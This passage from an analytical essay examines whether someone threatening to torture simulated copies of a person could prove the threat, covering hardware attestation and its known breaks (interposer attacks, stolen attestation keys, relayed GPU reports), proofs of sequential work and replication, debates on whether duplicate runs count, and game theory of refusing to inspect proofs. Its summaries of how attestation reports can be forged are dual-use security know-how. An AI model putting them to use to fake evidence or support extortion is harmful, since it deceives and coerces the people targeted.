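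To check the signature, the target downloads a certificate from AMD. The chip's ID identifies the certificate for the right signing key, and further certificates connect that key to AMD's root key. The target then knows that a genuine AMD chip loaded something with a particular hash. To check whether it was the published simulator, they build the simulator on their own computer and compare the hashes. This works only if the same source code always produces exactly the same file.

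The program can keep signing statements after the first report. Once running, it creates its own signing key and puts a fingerprint of the public key in the report, next to the target's number. It can then sign a message every second containing the number of steps completed, a hash of the current state and the latest random number from the target. The target has to read the published code to check that the program signs such messages only when they are true. The code could also count the copies, or contain an instruction to harm them if the target refuses.

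Asad and colleagues write, "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." If the virtual machine contains a back door, the chip still signs an accurate measurement of it. A simulator with an ordinary programming error also gets a valid report, and the threatener might exploit the error to take control after the launch. AMD's report covers only the launch, while Intel's equivalent, TDX, can also record software that the virtual machine loads later (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, *Proof of Cloud*, 2025).

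The private data that supposedly make the simulation a copy of this particular target are harder to deal with. If the threatener includes them in the initial contents, the target can't reproduce the measurement without having the data too. So the threatener would have to load the data afterwards and have the published code report a hash of them. That works like the commitment in a cryptographic proof, and the hidden data could likewise still make the simulation empty.

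### The attacker that the design leaves out

Engineers designed these systems for people who rent computers. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) distinguishes the party that runs the chip, the party that secures it and the party that controls the data. Usually these are a cloud provider, a manufacturer and a customer. Here the threatener both runs the chip and controls the data, so the manufacturer is the only independent party.

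SEV-SNP is designed to protect against hostile software run by the provider, but Asad and colleagues note that it assumes whoever physically houses the machine won't attack the hardware. That assumption is reasonable for customers of a large cloud company, which has guards, auditors and a reputation to protect, but not for the target, who has reason to distrust the person housing the machine.

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a processor and its memory. Teams from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*) and then TEE.fail (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). SGX is Intel's older protection, which covers part of a program rather than a whole virtual machine. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the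 third attack, Battering RAM.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Chips | What the researchers obtained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel third-generation Xeon | An SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers with the older DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory, including the ability to read and write anywhere in SGX's |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel fifth-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5, with the newer DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys, and a signing key from inside a protected AMD virtual machine |

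The Intel keys matter most to a target. Chuang and colleagues took them from machines with the status "UpToDate", which marks a fully trusted system, and could then sign any SGX or TDX report without using a protected area. A threatener with such a key could use a laptop to send a valid report about a simulator that isn't running. The WireTap researchers similarly told The Hacker News (2025) that their result lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

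TEE.fail reports extracting a key from software inside a virtual machine on AMD's chips, but does not report extracting the chip's attestation key, which stays inside the Secure Processor. That would still undermine the running messages described above. A threatener could start a real simulation, obtain a genuine report, steal the program's signing key, then switch the simulation off and keep sending signed messages about its progress.

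Forging a report for graphics processors required even less. The TEE.fail team passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running their workloads without protection. Goodin (2025) writes in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that NVIDIA's reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine, so the researchers could present a report from a graphics processor in someone else's computer. A threatener who claims to have enough hardware for a million copies could therefore support the claim with reports from other people's machines.

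Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues write that a hobbyist could build theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. This makes a valid report weaker evidence. Suppose a target thinks there is a 1% chance that the simulator is running, and assumes that a threatener who really was running it would send a genuine report. If half of all bluffers would send a forged one, a valid report raises the target's estimate only to about 2%. If one bluffer in a hundred would, it rises to about 50%. The one-in-a-hundred figure was plausible when an attack required a laboratory, but it is harder to defend now that the equipment costs about as much as a laptop, especially as a bluffer could also buy a stolen key.

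#### Attacks without opening the case

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) shows that some chips can be attacked even without physical access. Using only software, Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from EPYC Milan processors, the first AMD generation with SEV-SNP. The attack requires control of the server's main software and the ability to replace its firmware, both of which a server's owner has. With the root secret, an attacker can compute the signing key for every firmware version, old or new, so installing AMD's latest update does not restore trust in the chip.

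A target could refuse reports from Milan processors, but the list of chips to refuse may grow. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found another software-only way to forge AMD's reports, and AMD acknowledged the vulnerability.

#### What the manufacturers replied

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025) and lists fourth-generation Xeon, fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. Intel (2025) wrote that it did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability, for the two earlier attacks. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's TDX, reduce the risk to its graphics processors. AMD also saw no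 need to act on Shen and Qin's extraction of the root secret, because the attack begins with a flaw it had disclosed years earlier.

These replies match what the companies had promised in their technical documents, though not always their marketing. The underlying weakness is also hard to remove. Server chips encrypt identical data at the same memory address the same way every time, so an observer can recognize repetitions. Early versions of SGX used a stronger method, but only for a few hundred megabytes of memory, and servers may have a terabyte. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update. Newer Intel chips offer an extra integrity check that helps against attacks like Battering RAM.

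Intel advises people who rely on a report to find out how well the machine is physically protected, but an ordinary report doesn't include that information. Daniel Genkin, who worked on both WireTap and TEE.fail, told Goodin that a user can't check whether a server is "in a reputable facility or an attacker's basement". The target of a threat would have to assume that the attacker has physical access to the server.

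### Putting the machine in someone else's hands

Running the simulation in a data center owned by a company the target trusts would keep the threatener away from the hardware, but the target would need a way to verify that it ran there. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach et al., 2025) suggests that cloud providers publish the IDs of their chips. An Intel or AMD report is linked to the ID of the chip that signed it, so the target could check whether that chip is on the list.

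*Proof of Cloud* adds evidence from a second source. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module, a security component that records the software a machine starts. The cloud provider issues the module's certificate, and the target checks that the module's record matches the processor's report and that both come from the same physical machine. A threatener who relays a report from a computer at home would have no matching record from the provider. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues built the system with Intel TDX on Google's cloud and proved in a formal model that it resists relayed reports.

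*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, September 2026) proposed a simpler method. An organization signs and publishes a certificate for the ID of each processor it manages. The target first checks the manufacturer's attestation as usual, then checks that the organization has certified the same ID. An attestation key stolen from another machine doesn't help a forger, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to a different ID. In Sakurai's tests, an ordinary check of an Intel TDX report took about 14 milliseconds, and the extra step added about 5.

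Any organization can issue such certificates, which makes the method easy to adopt but also lets the threatener found an organization and certify their own basement. A certificate can therefore convince the target only as far as they trust whoever signed it. A group of companies that run protected machines, including Secret Labs, has tried to avoid relying on one signer by checking the location of each other's servers. According to Sakurai, the group's shared registry can require members to witness a machine in person, and a majority has to approve each addition. But members would approve a machine without knowing what its owner will run on it.

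A threatener who once owned the machine might have extracted its keys before handing it over, and could then forge reports with an ID that the new custodian has endorsed. Sakurai suggests that organizations reset such data when they install a machine, if the chip allows it. The target would be safer with a server that the custodian bought new. The custodian should also control the firmware and the software that manages the virtual machines, because locked doors don't stop attacks like Shen and Qin's.

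#### A custodian for a threat

Even if the data center guards the hardware perfectly, it also has to be willing to host a threat of torture. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues treat the data center as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", on the grounds that a provider that attacked its own hardware would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain. This is plausible for a bank's records. But a provider that cares about its reputation also has good reason to shut the simulation down as soon as somebody complains, and the target can learn where to complain from a proof of location. SEV-SNP would not prevent the shutdown, because it keeps the operator from reading or altering the virtual machine but not from ending it. If the provider learned of the threat and kept the machine running, the target would have little reason to still consider it disinterested.

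A threatener might try to keep the custodian's name secret. In their workshop paper, Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge proof that shows a machine is in a provider's data center without disclosing which provider. They meant to protect honest customers' privacy, but a blackmailer could use the proof too. The target could write to every provider on the list, but the encryption that protects customers' data would make it hard for any of them to tell which customer was simulating somebody. The threatener would then avoid the main difficulty with custody, at least for a while. However, the target would have to trust every provider on the list, because a single dishonest one could host the forgery.

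Custody is less reassuring when a government makes the threat. Goodin notes it is unclear whether governments could compel a cloud company to attack its own protected machines. Some governments could also run the data center themselves.

### Which route asks for more trust

Cryptographic proof and attestation can support the same claim, that a particular program ran, but they fail in different ways.

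| | Cryptographic proof | Attested hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the target must trust | The mathematics behind the commitment, and the checking software | The manufacturer, its chips and firmware, whoever houses the machine, and the checking software |
| Known ways to cheat | Break the commitment, or find a gap in the protocol or checking software | Equipment costing under $1,000, or software alone on some chips |
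| Chance that a false claim passes | Calculable, and negligible if the assumptions hold | No known way to calculate it |
| Time needed for ten simulated minutes, on the same machines | About 12 hours to a week | About ten minutes |

Unlike a proof, attestation can be undermined by a threatener who owns the machine and can tamper with its hardware in private. A report signed with a stolen key looks exactly like a genuine one, so if the target later learns that a chip was vulnerable, they have to reconsider every report signed with its key while the threatener could have had it.

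Attestation also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, which the cryptographic route does not. The manufacturer, or anyone who obtained its root key, could certify a chip that doesn't exist. Few blackmailers could do this, but those able to simulate a person are more likely to be among them.

Attested hardware doesn't avoid the worry about elliptic curves either, because AMD and Intel both sign their reports with elliptic-curve schemes. A target who is uneasy about such schemes can ask for a hash-based proof, but existing chips can't sign in a different way.

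Attestation is faster than cryptographic proof, but a target with enough time could use both rather than rely on attestation alone. The attested program would sign a hash of its trace as it ran, and the threatener would later have to supply a cryptographic proof about a trace with exactly that hash. The signed report would give the target early evidence that the program was running at that moment, and the proof would confirm days later that the committed trace was correct. A threatener who demands an answer within ten minutes can offer only the report, which a bluffer may be able to forge convincingly.

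## The case that a valid proof says less than the threat needs

A target who receives a valid cryptographic proof, and finds nothing wrong with the cryptography, knows that a formal statement is true: the threatener holds a correct execution trace of a certain program, run on certain hidden starting data. But the threatener claimed much more, that a million people with the target's memories are inside a computer at this moment. Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement amounts to that claim, because the proof system only checks equations about the trace.

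### What the check covers and what it leaves to judgment

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, the sequel to *Precommitments*, divides the trust that any such check requires into two parts. The kernel is the mechanism that does the checking. The context is the background knowledge that lets a person treat the result as information about what they care about. In the essay's example, a child promises not to play a new video game during exam week, and the parent locks the game and the console in a safe with a timer. However closely the parent inspects the safe, which is the kernel, they won't learn whether the child will play at a friend's house.

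The essay illustrates the difference with two disasters in cryptocurrency. The DAO was an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016 attackers exploited a bug in the program and drained about $50 million. A mathematical proof that the code did what its designers intended might have prevented the theft. Terra was the system behind UST, a coin meant to stay at one dollar because holders could always exchange it for a dollar's worth of a second coin, LUNA. In 2022 the public lost confidence in both coins, and $45 billion of market value disappeared in under a week. The code had no bug, but UST's price depended on what traders believed about LUNA, which the specification didn't cover.

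Forged chip reports and gaps in proof software resemble the DAO's bug. Engineers can find such flaws and often repair them, but they can't know whether they have found them all. For example, Tristan Stérin used an AI model to search for bugs in programs that check mathematical proofs, and found seven ways to make one of them, Rocq, accept a false theorem. Rocq's developers have since fixed all seven. A flawless proof about a program that simulates nobody would be a failure like Terra's, and better cryptography would not prevent it.

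A threatener can reply that the target should ask for proof of a richer statement, one that includes the date, the number of copies, or whatever else matters. This reply has some force, since each addition moves something from the context into the statement being proved. The claim that N copies are running now is a fair test of how far the reply can go, because it is the plainest part of the threat and seems to involve only computers and clocks.

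### Dating a run

A proof of correct execution doesn't show when the computation ran. A threatener who ran a simulation last year can prove it today, and the proof will look the same as a proof of a run that ended this morning.

With the protocol described earlier, the target knows the earliest and latest times at which the trace could have been computed. The earliest is when the target sends the fresh random number, and the latest is when the commitment to the trace arrives. If the target sends the number at noon and receives the commitment at 12:10, somebody computed the trace in those ten minutes, even if the proof arrives a week later.

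A threatener who wants to convince many people at once can replace the target's number with one from a public beacon, which regularly publishes unpredictable numbers, such as the hashes of new Bitcoin blocks. The beacon's number sets the earliest time for everyone. To establish the latest time, those people also need a reliable record of when the threatener published the commitment.

#### Proofs of sequential work

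Cryptographers have also found a way to show that a computation took a long time. In Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan's 2013 paper, *Publicly Verifiable Proofs of Sequential Work*, the prover starts from a fresh puzzle and computes a long series of labels, each of which is the hash of several earlier labels. The prover commits to all the labels with a Merkle tree. The verifier then picks a few at random, asks for the labels that went into them, and recomputes the hashes. The labels are linked so that a long chain remains even if a fair share of them are removed. A prover who invents many labels will therefore probably fail a spot check, and one who invents only a few still has to compute a long chain. Running thousands of machines in parallel doesn't help, because each hash in the chain needs the result of the one before.

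In *Simple proofs of sequential work*, Cohen and Pietrzak (2018) found a simpler pattern in which the prover needs to keep only a few dozen labels in memory at a time, even for a chain of a trillion labels. With 21 spot checks, a prover who has done only 80% of the sequential work passes less than 1% of the time.

If a threatener starts such a chain from a commitment to the simulation's starting data, the chain's length shows how long ago the data existed, even if nobody received the commitment at the time. Mahmoody and colleagues suggest that a stock analyst could use this method to prove that a prediction came before the price change, and a threatener could do the same with predictions of the target's behavior. Landerreche, Schaffner and Stevens built a timestamping protocol on sequential work and defined exactly how far a dishonest operator can cheat. At first the operator can't falsify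 any part of the record, and the greatest age they can fake grows only in proportion to the time that has passed.

The threatener could also link the chain to the simulation by taking the random noise for each step from the latest hash and feeding a hash of the resulting state back into the chain. This would set a minimum time for the run, although that minimum might be short. If the simulation takes a thousand steps per simulated second, ten simulated minutes contain 600,000 steps, and a processor can compute that many hashes in under a second. The threatener would need to insert many extra hashes between steps for the chain to show that the run took minutes.

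#### A chain that depends on memory

Even a long chain measures time only relative to the speed of one processor core, as Mahmoody and colleagues acknowledge, and a company can build chips that compute hashes much faster than an ordinary computer. In *PoSME*, Condrey (2026) tries to narrow this advantage by making the prover wait for memory. The prover fills a gigabyte with data derived from a unique seed. Each step reads eight blocks, and the content of each block determines where to find the next. The step then overwrites one block, so the prover can't regenerate the data from the seed without much computation. Hashing takes less than 3.5% of the time, and almost all the rest is spent waiting for memory. Over two decades, that delay in fetching a random item improved only 1.3-fold, while the amount of data that memory can deliver per second improved twentyfold.

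In Condrey's tests, graphics processors were 14 to 19 times slower at this task than the ordinary processors beside them. Condrey estimates that a custom chip with the fastest memory would be only about 1.3 times as fast. The recommended proof has 67 million steps and takes 2 to 3.5 minutes on modern machines.

Condrey summarizes the main limitation as "Steps, not time". Among the ordinary computers tested, the slowest took 2.3 times as long per step as the fastest, a wider gap than custom hardware is expected to create. A target should therefore convert steps into minutes using the speed of the fastest machine they can imagine the threatener owning. Condrey suggests adding numbers from a public beacon during the run, which would tie it to real dates, or having protected hardware sign the start and end times, though signing brings back the problem of stolen attestation keys. The steps are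 also unrelated to any brain simulation, so a threatener could pass the whole test without simulating anyone, unless a separate proof shows that the steps and the simulation depended on each other throughout.

#### Whether the copies have to be running now

All these methods can show only that a simulation ran in the past. By the time a commitment reaches the target, the threatener may have switched the simulation off. The threatener could shrink this delay to about a second by sending a new commitment every second, each containing the target's latest random number, but could prove those commitments correct only much later.

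This gap may matter less to the threat than it seems. Elga's principle of Indifference doesn't require the copies to exist at the same time as the target. The threatener wrote the letter, so a month before posting it they could have simulated the target reading it. Someone who receives the letter today might then be one of last month's copies, with the punishment still ahead of them. The computer's speed makes no difference to a copy either, since ten simulated minutes presumably feel like ten minutes whether they take an hour or a second to compute.

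### A million proofs of one run

The number of copies is harder to prove than the date. A deterministic program on a fixed input always produces the same trace, so a threatener can run it once and claim to have run it a million times. Checking for identical proofs would not expose this, because a zero-knowledge proof contains fresh random numbers that hide the trace, and the threatener can also add random data to each commitment. A million proofs of a single run would then look like proofs of a million different runs.

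A company paid to store three copies of a file has a similar temptation to keep only one and answer every query from it, since the customer can't easily tell the difference. Benet, Dalrymple and Greco (2017) set out to prevent this in *Proof of Replication*. *Scaling Proof-of-Replication for Filecoin Mining*, by Fisch, Bonneau and colleagues, describes the basic method. Each copy gets its own identifier. The company combines each block of the file with a hash of the identifier, then applies an encoding that is slow to compute but quick to undo. Later the customer asks for a few random blocks of each encoded copy and allows only a short time to answer. A company that kept only one copy can't rebuild the missing blocks before the deadline.

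The delay makes large files slow to prepare. With an encoding that takes ten minutes per block, Fisch and colleagues could prepare a 50-kilobyte file in under an hour, but a gigabyte in small blocks would take more than 13 days on a machine with limited parallelism. They therefore chain the blocks together, in the same kind of pattern used in proofs of sequential work, so that each block can have a shorter delay.

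Even so, these proofs don't quite force the company to keep separate copies. Fisch (2018) writes in *PoReps* that they "fundamentally cannot guarantee that the data is stored redundantly". A company could lay all its copies end to end, use the first few hundred bits as a key to encrypt everything after them, and leave the key at the front. It could reverse this quickly enough to pass every check, but if those first bits were lost, all the copies would be lost. Cryptography guarantees only that the company uses about as much space as the copies would need, and Fisch (2018) shows in *Tight Proofs of Space and Replication* that a designer can bring the guaranteed amount as close to the full amount as they like. Fisch relies on incentives to keep the copies separate, because a company that already has to pay for the space saves almost nothing by scrambling its contents.

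Scrambling wouldn't matter to a threatener's target, who doesn't care whether the copies would survive a disk failure. But a proof of storage doesn't show that anyone ran the stored data. A threatener could buy enough disks for a million brain states and pass every test without running any of them. Moran and Orlov extended proofs of storage to show that someone kept data over a period of time, but a brain state can sit on a disk for a year without being run.

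#### Giving each run its own input

In the earlier plan for spot-checking a million runs, each run had its own random number. That number could identify the run, since runs with different numbers would have different traces.

It is hard to make the runs different without also making the people in them different. If the identifier only disguises the states, for example by adding a number to each one that the threatener can subtract again, the threatener can compute a single run and apply a million disguises afterwards. Making the disguise slow, as in proofs of replication, would force the threatener to do a million slow encodings, but still only one simulation. If the identifier instead changes the simulated neurons, the threatener has to compute each run separately, but the copies may soon have different thoughts, and indifference covers only copies whose experience matches the target's.

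Some cases fall between these extremes, because two brains can differ in detail without feeling any different. Noise in the last decimal places of each neuron's voltage would affect all the later arithmetic, so the threatener couldn't add it at the end. But the noise might not change the copy's thoughts for a while. The length of that delay depends on how brains work, and a target would have to know it before the proof could establish the number.

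The threatener would also have to show that the runs shared no work. Mahmoody and colleagues mention a similar concern about using puzzles to discourage spam. To deter a spammer, a thousand solutions must take about a thousand times as much computation as one. Forcing the sender to work sequentially on each puzzle doesn't help, because a spammer can solve many puzzles in parallel. Simulations of the same brain overlap far more than random puzzles do, and nobody has shown that a million slightly different runs would take a million times as much computation as one.

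### Whether identical runs add up

Even if a threatener runs the same program on a million separate machines, without added noise, it is an open question whether this produces a million experiences. *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) distinguishes Duplication, the view that it does, from Unification, the view that there is one experience with many physical bases. Bostrom could find only one philosopher who had explicitly taken a position, Arnold Zuboff, who favored Unification and went on to argue that all conscious life contains only one person.

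Unification counts each distinct experience once, so the threatener gains nothing by running more than one identical copy. For a target who is 99% sure that a million copies exist, the chance of being a copy would fall from at least 99% to about one half, whichever rule the target uses for weighing populous worlds. Adding slight noise to the copies wouldn't raise that chance again as long as they felt exactly the same.

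Bostrom argues for Duplication partly from the moral consequences of Unification. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so there would be no hedonistic reason not to do it. The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause any pain, since every possible pain would already exist.

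He also argues that, in an infinite universe, Unification would stop measurements from being evidence for anything. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, but in an infinite universe some observers will by bad luck measure 3.1. A reading of 2.7 is good evidence because far more observers get that reading if it is correct. If identical experiences count only once, as Unification holds, the mistaken readings are as numerous as the correct ones, and 2.7 loses that support. These arguments don't strictly refute Unification, but they make it hard to accept, so a target has little reason to rely on it.

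#### What makes two runs two

Duplication, the view that running the same mind twice produces two experiences, doesn't settle what counts as a second run. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a simulated mind. He pictures a plane that divides every wire lengthwise, slides a thin insulating sheet into the plane, and then pulls the halves apart, which leaves two computers. Imagining a plane changes nothing, and pulling the halves apart only moves two halves that already work independently, so the second experience must begin when the insulation goes in. But no current was crossing the plane, so the insulation changes only what each half would do if something went wrong in the other. Without it, current could have flowed around a blockage in one half by passing through the other.

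The number of copies therefore depends partly on events that never happen, which a trace does not record. Some servers, for instance, run every calculation on two processors for safety. If the server merges their results after each tiny operation, Bostrom's reasoning implies that a simulation on it is one person, because neither processor ever carries on a long computation alone. If the processors work separately all day and the server compares their results in the evening, it implies that there are two people, even though the traces are the same as in the first case.

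The number of copies may not be a whole number. Bostrom considers a computer whose components each give the right output only with some probability, say 99%, but that happens to complete a run without an error. As the components become less reliable, the run becomes more like a coincidence that merely resembles a computation. He sees no natural place to draw a line, so he suggests that such a machine might produce 0.85 of an experience. He also says there may be no fact of the matter in such cases. On either view, a threatener who proves that N correct traces exist has not proved that there are N copies.

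### From the trace to the process

A proof with knowledge soundness shows that the threatener could produce the whole trace. Whether it also shows that the simulation took place depends on how else someone could have obtained the trace.

Mahmoody and colleagues prove that if a hash function behaves like a random oracle, nobody can produce a chain of hashes faster than by computing them one after another, except with negligible probability. No such theorem covers simulated brains. The threatener chooses the starting data, and might choose a brain that returns to exactly the same state every second. They could then compute one second and copy it 600 times to get a ten-minute trace. Adding fresh noise at every step would prevent this, but the target can't be sure that there are no other shortcuts.

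If there are no shortcuts, somebody computed every state from the one before, which is what running a program is. This makes the objection that the threatener has proved "only" a trace much weaker. A threatener who honestly generates the trace has run the simulation, whether or not they meant to.

The trace doesn't show how many times the computation ran, or whether it is running again. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Consciousness of simulations and uploads*, one reader describes an electronic brain that has a vivid experience while a computer logs every change in every neuron. Someone then builds a second brain whose neurons ignore their inputs and repeat the logged changes. The two brains pass through the same states, but in the second, no neuron affects any other. Another commenter asks what separates a real implementation of an algorithm from a video replay of one. Bostrom would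 say the second brain doesn't implement the computation, because its parts would do the same thing whatever their neighbors did. On this view, a threatener who has bought a log and plays it back isn't running anyone, but can still prove that the log is correct.

Attested hardware has an advantage here, because a genuine report is evidence about a physical process on a particular chip. The chip IDs would also help a target count machines, if the threatener can't forge the reports.

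Producing the proof may involve running the simulation again. In Cohen and Pietrzak's scheme, a prover who keeps only a few labels in memory has to recompute all of them when the verifier's questions arrive, which doubles the sequential work. The trace of a simulated brain could be too large to store, so a threatener might save the state once a minute and recompute the minutes in between while building the proof. If Duplication is true and the simulation is conscious, the target's request for proof would make the copy live through those minutes again.

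## The case for refusing to look at the proof

Defenders of the third view see no reason for the target to do the work of checking any of this evidence. A valid proof makes the target more likely to pay and gives them nothing in return. And if the threatener expects the target not to read the proof, producing one is a waste of money.

### Why verify an opponent's commitment?

In game theory, a commitment is an act that binds someone to a later action, not the fingerprint that fixes a program. A threatener could commit by building a machine that harms the copies automatically unless the target pays. In 2010, readers of Stuart Armstrong's puzzle about the machine and its keeper discussed whether the machine could prove such a commitment. One reader observed that the keeper could refuse to look at the proof, and asked more generally why a person or a machine would do the work of verifying an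 opponent's commitment when they would be better off if the opponent couldn't commit at all.

Someone answered that the machine has already committed to carrying out its threat if the keeper refuses to inspect its code. The questioner agreed that anyone who believed this would look, but asked how the keeper could come to believe it, rather than the opposite, without looking.

The threatener has no good answer to a target who refuses to look. They can offer a second proof that they will punish anyone who ignores the first, but the target can ignore that one too. However many proofs the threatener adds, the target has only their word for the last one. The target might still believe the threat if the threatener had a reputation for punishing people who don't look. The target might also reason that anyone clever enough to simulate people would have thought to commit to punishing those who don't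 look. But someone that clever would also see that they gain nothing by threatening people who never read the threats, so this reasoning supports either conclusion.

The regress keeps the threatener from proving the commitment to an unwilling target, but it doesn't remove the target's suspicion. Suppose a target thinks there is a 5% chance that they are a copy who will be tortured for not looking, and considers the torture a hundred times as bad as giving in. If they think only about the letter in front of them, they should give in. The case for refusing therefore depends on how refusing affects the threatener's decision to send the letter.

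### When the threat pays

Suppose a proof costs the threatener 2 units, a target who complies is worth 4, and carrying out the harm costs 1. Let q now stand for the share of targets who inspect the proof and comply. The others refuse, and the threatener punishes them. The average profit per target is

4q − (1 − q) − 2 = 5q − 3,

so the threat pays only if q is greater than 0.6. If every target refuses, the threatener loses 3 on each.

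Cheaper proofs make the threat harder to deter. If a proof cost 0.2, the threat would be profitable as soon as 24% of targets complied. If it cost 4, the threat could never be profitable. A letter without a proof costs almost nothing, so bluffing is worthwhile if anyone gives in to one. Targets who insist on a proof at least impose a cost on the threatener, while those who never comply deprive the threatener of income.

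This protection is partly a public good. If 80% of targets comply, the threatener earns an average of 1 per target and still punishes the other 20%. One more person who refuses barely changes q and suffers the harm. Refusing protects an individual only if the threatener can tell in advance who will refuse and leaves those people alone.

A threatener with faithful copies of you should be able to foresee a refusal, and better copies make it easier to foresee. A participant in the 2010 discussion argued that any machine that knows you well enough to simulate you also knows whether threatening you is pointless. But to find out, the threatener may have to run a copy of you reading the letter. Even someone who always refuses could therefore find themselves reading it, because they might be that copy. If the copy refuses, the original may never receive a letter.

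### Making refusal visible

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling collected many cases in which people gain by limiting themselves. A business that uses a collection agency to recover money it is owed can still make demands, but it no longer hears the debtors' pleas or threats. Schelling also noted that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect potential victims. Such a penalty would help a target who doesn't trust their own resolve.

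In a story often used to illustrate these ideas, two parachutists land far apart and have to meet. One has a radio that can send but not receive, so they announce their location and wait, and the other has to do all the walking. A parachutist with a working radio would therefore benefit from breaking its receiver, but they would benefit just as much from pretending it was broken, so the other has reason to doubt them. A target who announces that they never look at proofs has the same problem, because the threatener may suspect them of secretly looking.

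A target who accepts only live proofs can keep the threatener from proving anything without the target's cooperation. A live proof requires the target's computer to send the challenges, so the threatener can see whether the target took part. If the proof is a single file, the target can open it in private, or a friend can open it and tell them the result. Decision theorists on the same forum called the first kind of procedure consensual and the second unilateral. One of them argued that an agent who can prove its program unilaterally should first bind itself to a deal that unfairly favors it, and then prove that it has done so.

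There is also a mathematical reason to treat not looking as a form of commitment. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) studies games in which a sender with private information sends a message and a receiver then acts. It compares receivers who can commit in advance to a response to each message, possibly a random one, with receivers who can only decide in advance how much of the message they will see. It proves that the best result is the same in both cases when the receiver has just two possible actions. A target who must comply or refuse has two actions, so someone who can't trust themselves to stand firm might do as well by controlling what they see.

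The target may do better by opening some proofs than by opening none. In the worked game, a target who opens half of all proofs and complies when they are valid leaves the threatener with an average loss of 0.5, provided the threatener knows those odds. Such a target could still notice some of the bluffs. With proofs at 0.2 units each, the target would have to open fewer than 24% for the threatener to lose on average. The theorem assumes that the receiver can't peek. It covers messages and responses, but not a sender who later punishes the receiver for failing to read, so it doesn't address a threatener who claims to have already committed to that punishment.

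### What agents can achieve by reading each other's programs

Another line of research gives agents a reason to look. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that rational players can both cooperate if they submit programs that read each other's source code. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting something else. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

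Commitment games generalize the idea. Each player submits a device, such as a program or a contract, that chooses an action based on the other players' devices. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that the devices have to respond to one another because no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper also warns that revealing one's strategy or source code may be impractical.

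*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends these games to players with secrets. In its example, two countries are close to war. The second country could avoid the war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the first country could then attack. So the second country keeps the inspectors out, and if the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, war follows. A conditional device solves the problem by disclosing the secret only to a country whose own device rules out exploiting it.

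Their main theorem describes every outcome that such devices can sustain. An outcome can be an equilibrium if it is feasible and gives each player at least what they could expect if all the others joined to punish them. The punishers share their secrets with one another but not with the player they punish. The proof constructs these devices. Each one discloses its owner's secrets and plays its part in the agreed outcome if the other devices are the expected ones. Otherwise, it helps punish whoever submitted a different one. The theorem assumes that players submit their devices simultaneously, that nobody can disclose a false secret, and that everyone can observe a common source of randomness.

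In the worked game, the theorem allows equilibria both with and without extortion. Suppose paying is less bad for the target than being harmed. In one equilibrium, the threatener's device harms anyone who doesn't pay, and the target's device pays. In another, the target's device refuses to pay no matter what it reads, and the threatener's device leaves the target alone. In both cases, neither player gains by changing only their own device, so something other than mutual transparency has to determine whether extortion occurs.

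DiGiovanni and Clifton's model also allows for refusing to look, since a player may submit a device that ignores everyone else's. Other devices can respond to that choice, much as the threatener in the 2010 discussion was supposed to punish keepers who didn't inspect its code. But in the model the punishing device exists and the other devices can read it, whereas the target in the 2010 discussion has only heard that such a punisher exists. These results describe what agents can do after reading each other's programs, but don't explain why a potential victim would start reading.

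A target may still have reason to look at some proofs. It gains by verifying a proof that someone has bound themselves not to make threats, and it could refuse to open any other proof from that person until it has checked that one. The condition would exclude threateners but not honest business partners.

#### Programs that simulate each other

Tennenholtz's program has the drawback that it defects against any program that differs from it by even a single character. Caspar Oesterheld's alternative cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and does whatever that program would do against it. The occasional unconditional cooperation stops the two programs from simulating each other forever.

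DiGiovanni and Clifton adapted this method to conditional disclosure. Their programs can't tell how many levels of simulation they are in, because a program that could detect a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game. Like Dr. Evil, each program has to choose without being able to tell whether it is the original, but here the uncertainty helps both sides cooperate. A program can still gain a little by cheating, at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game if the chance of unconditional cooperation is 1% at each level.

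The players still need a way to show that the code they share determines what they do. Attested hardware or a cryptographic proof could help, so the tools a threatener might use would also be useful to agents who want to cooperate. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have the transparency and commitment that the theorem requires.

### Telling a threat from an offer

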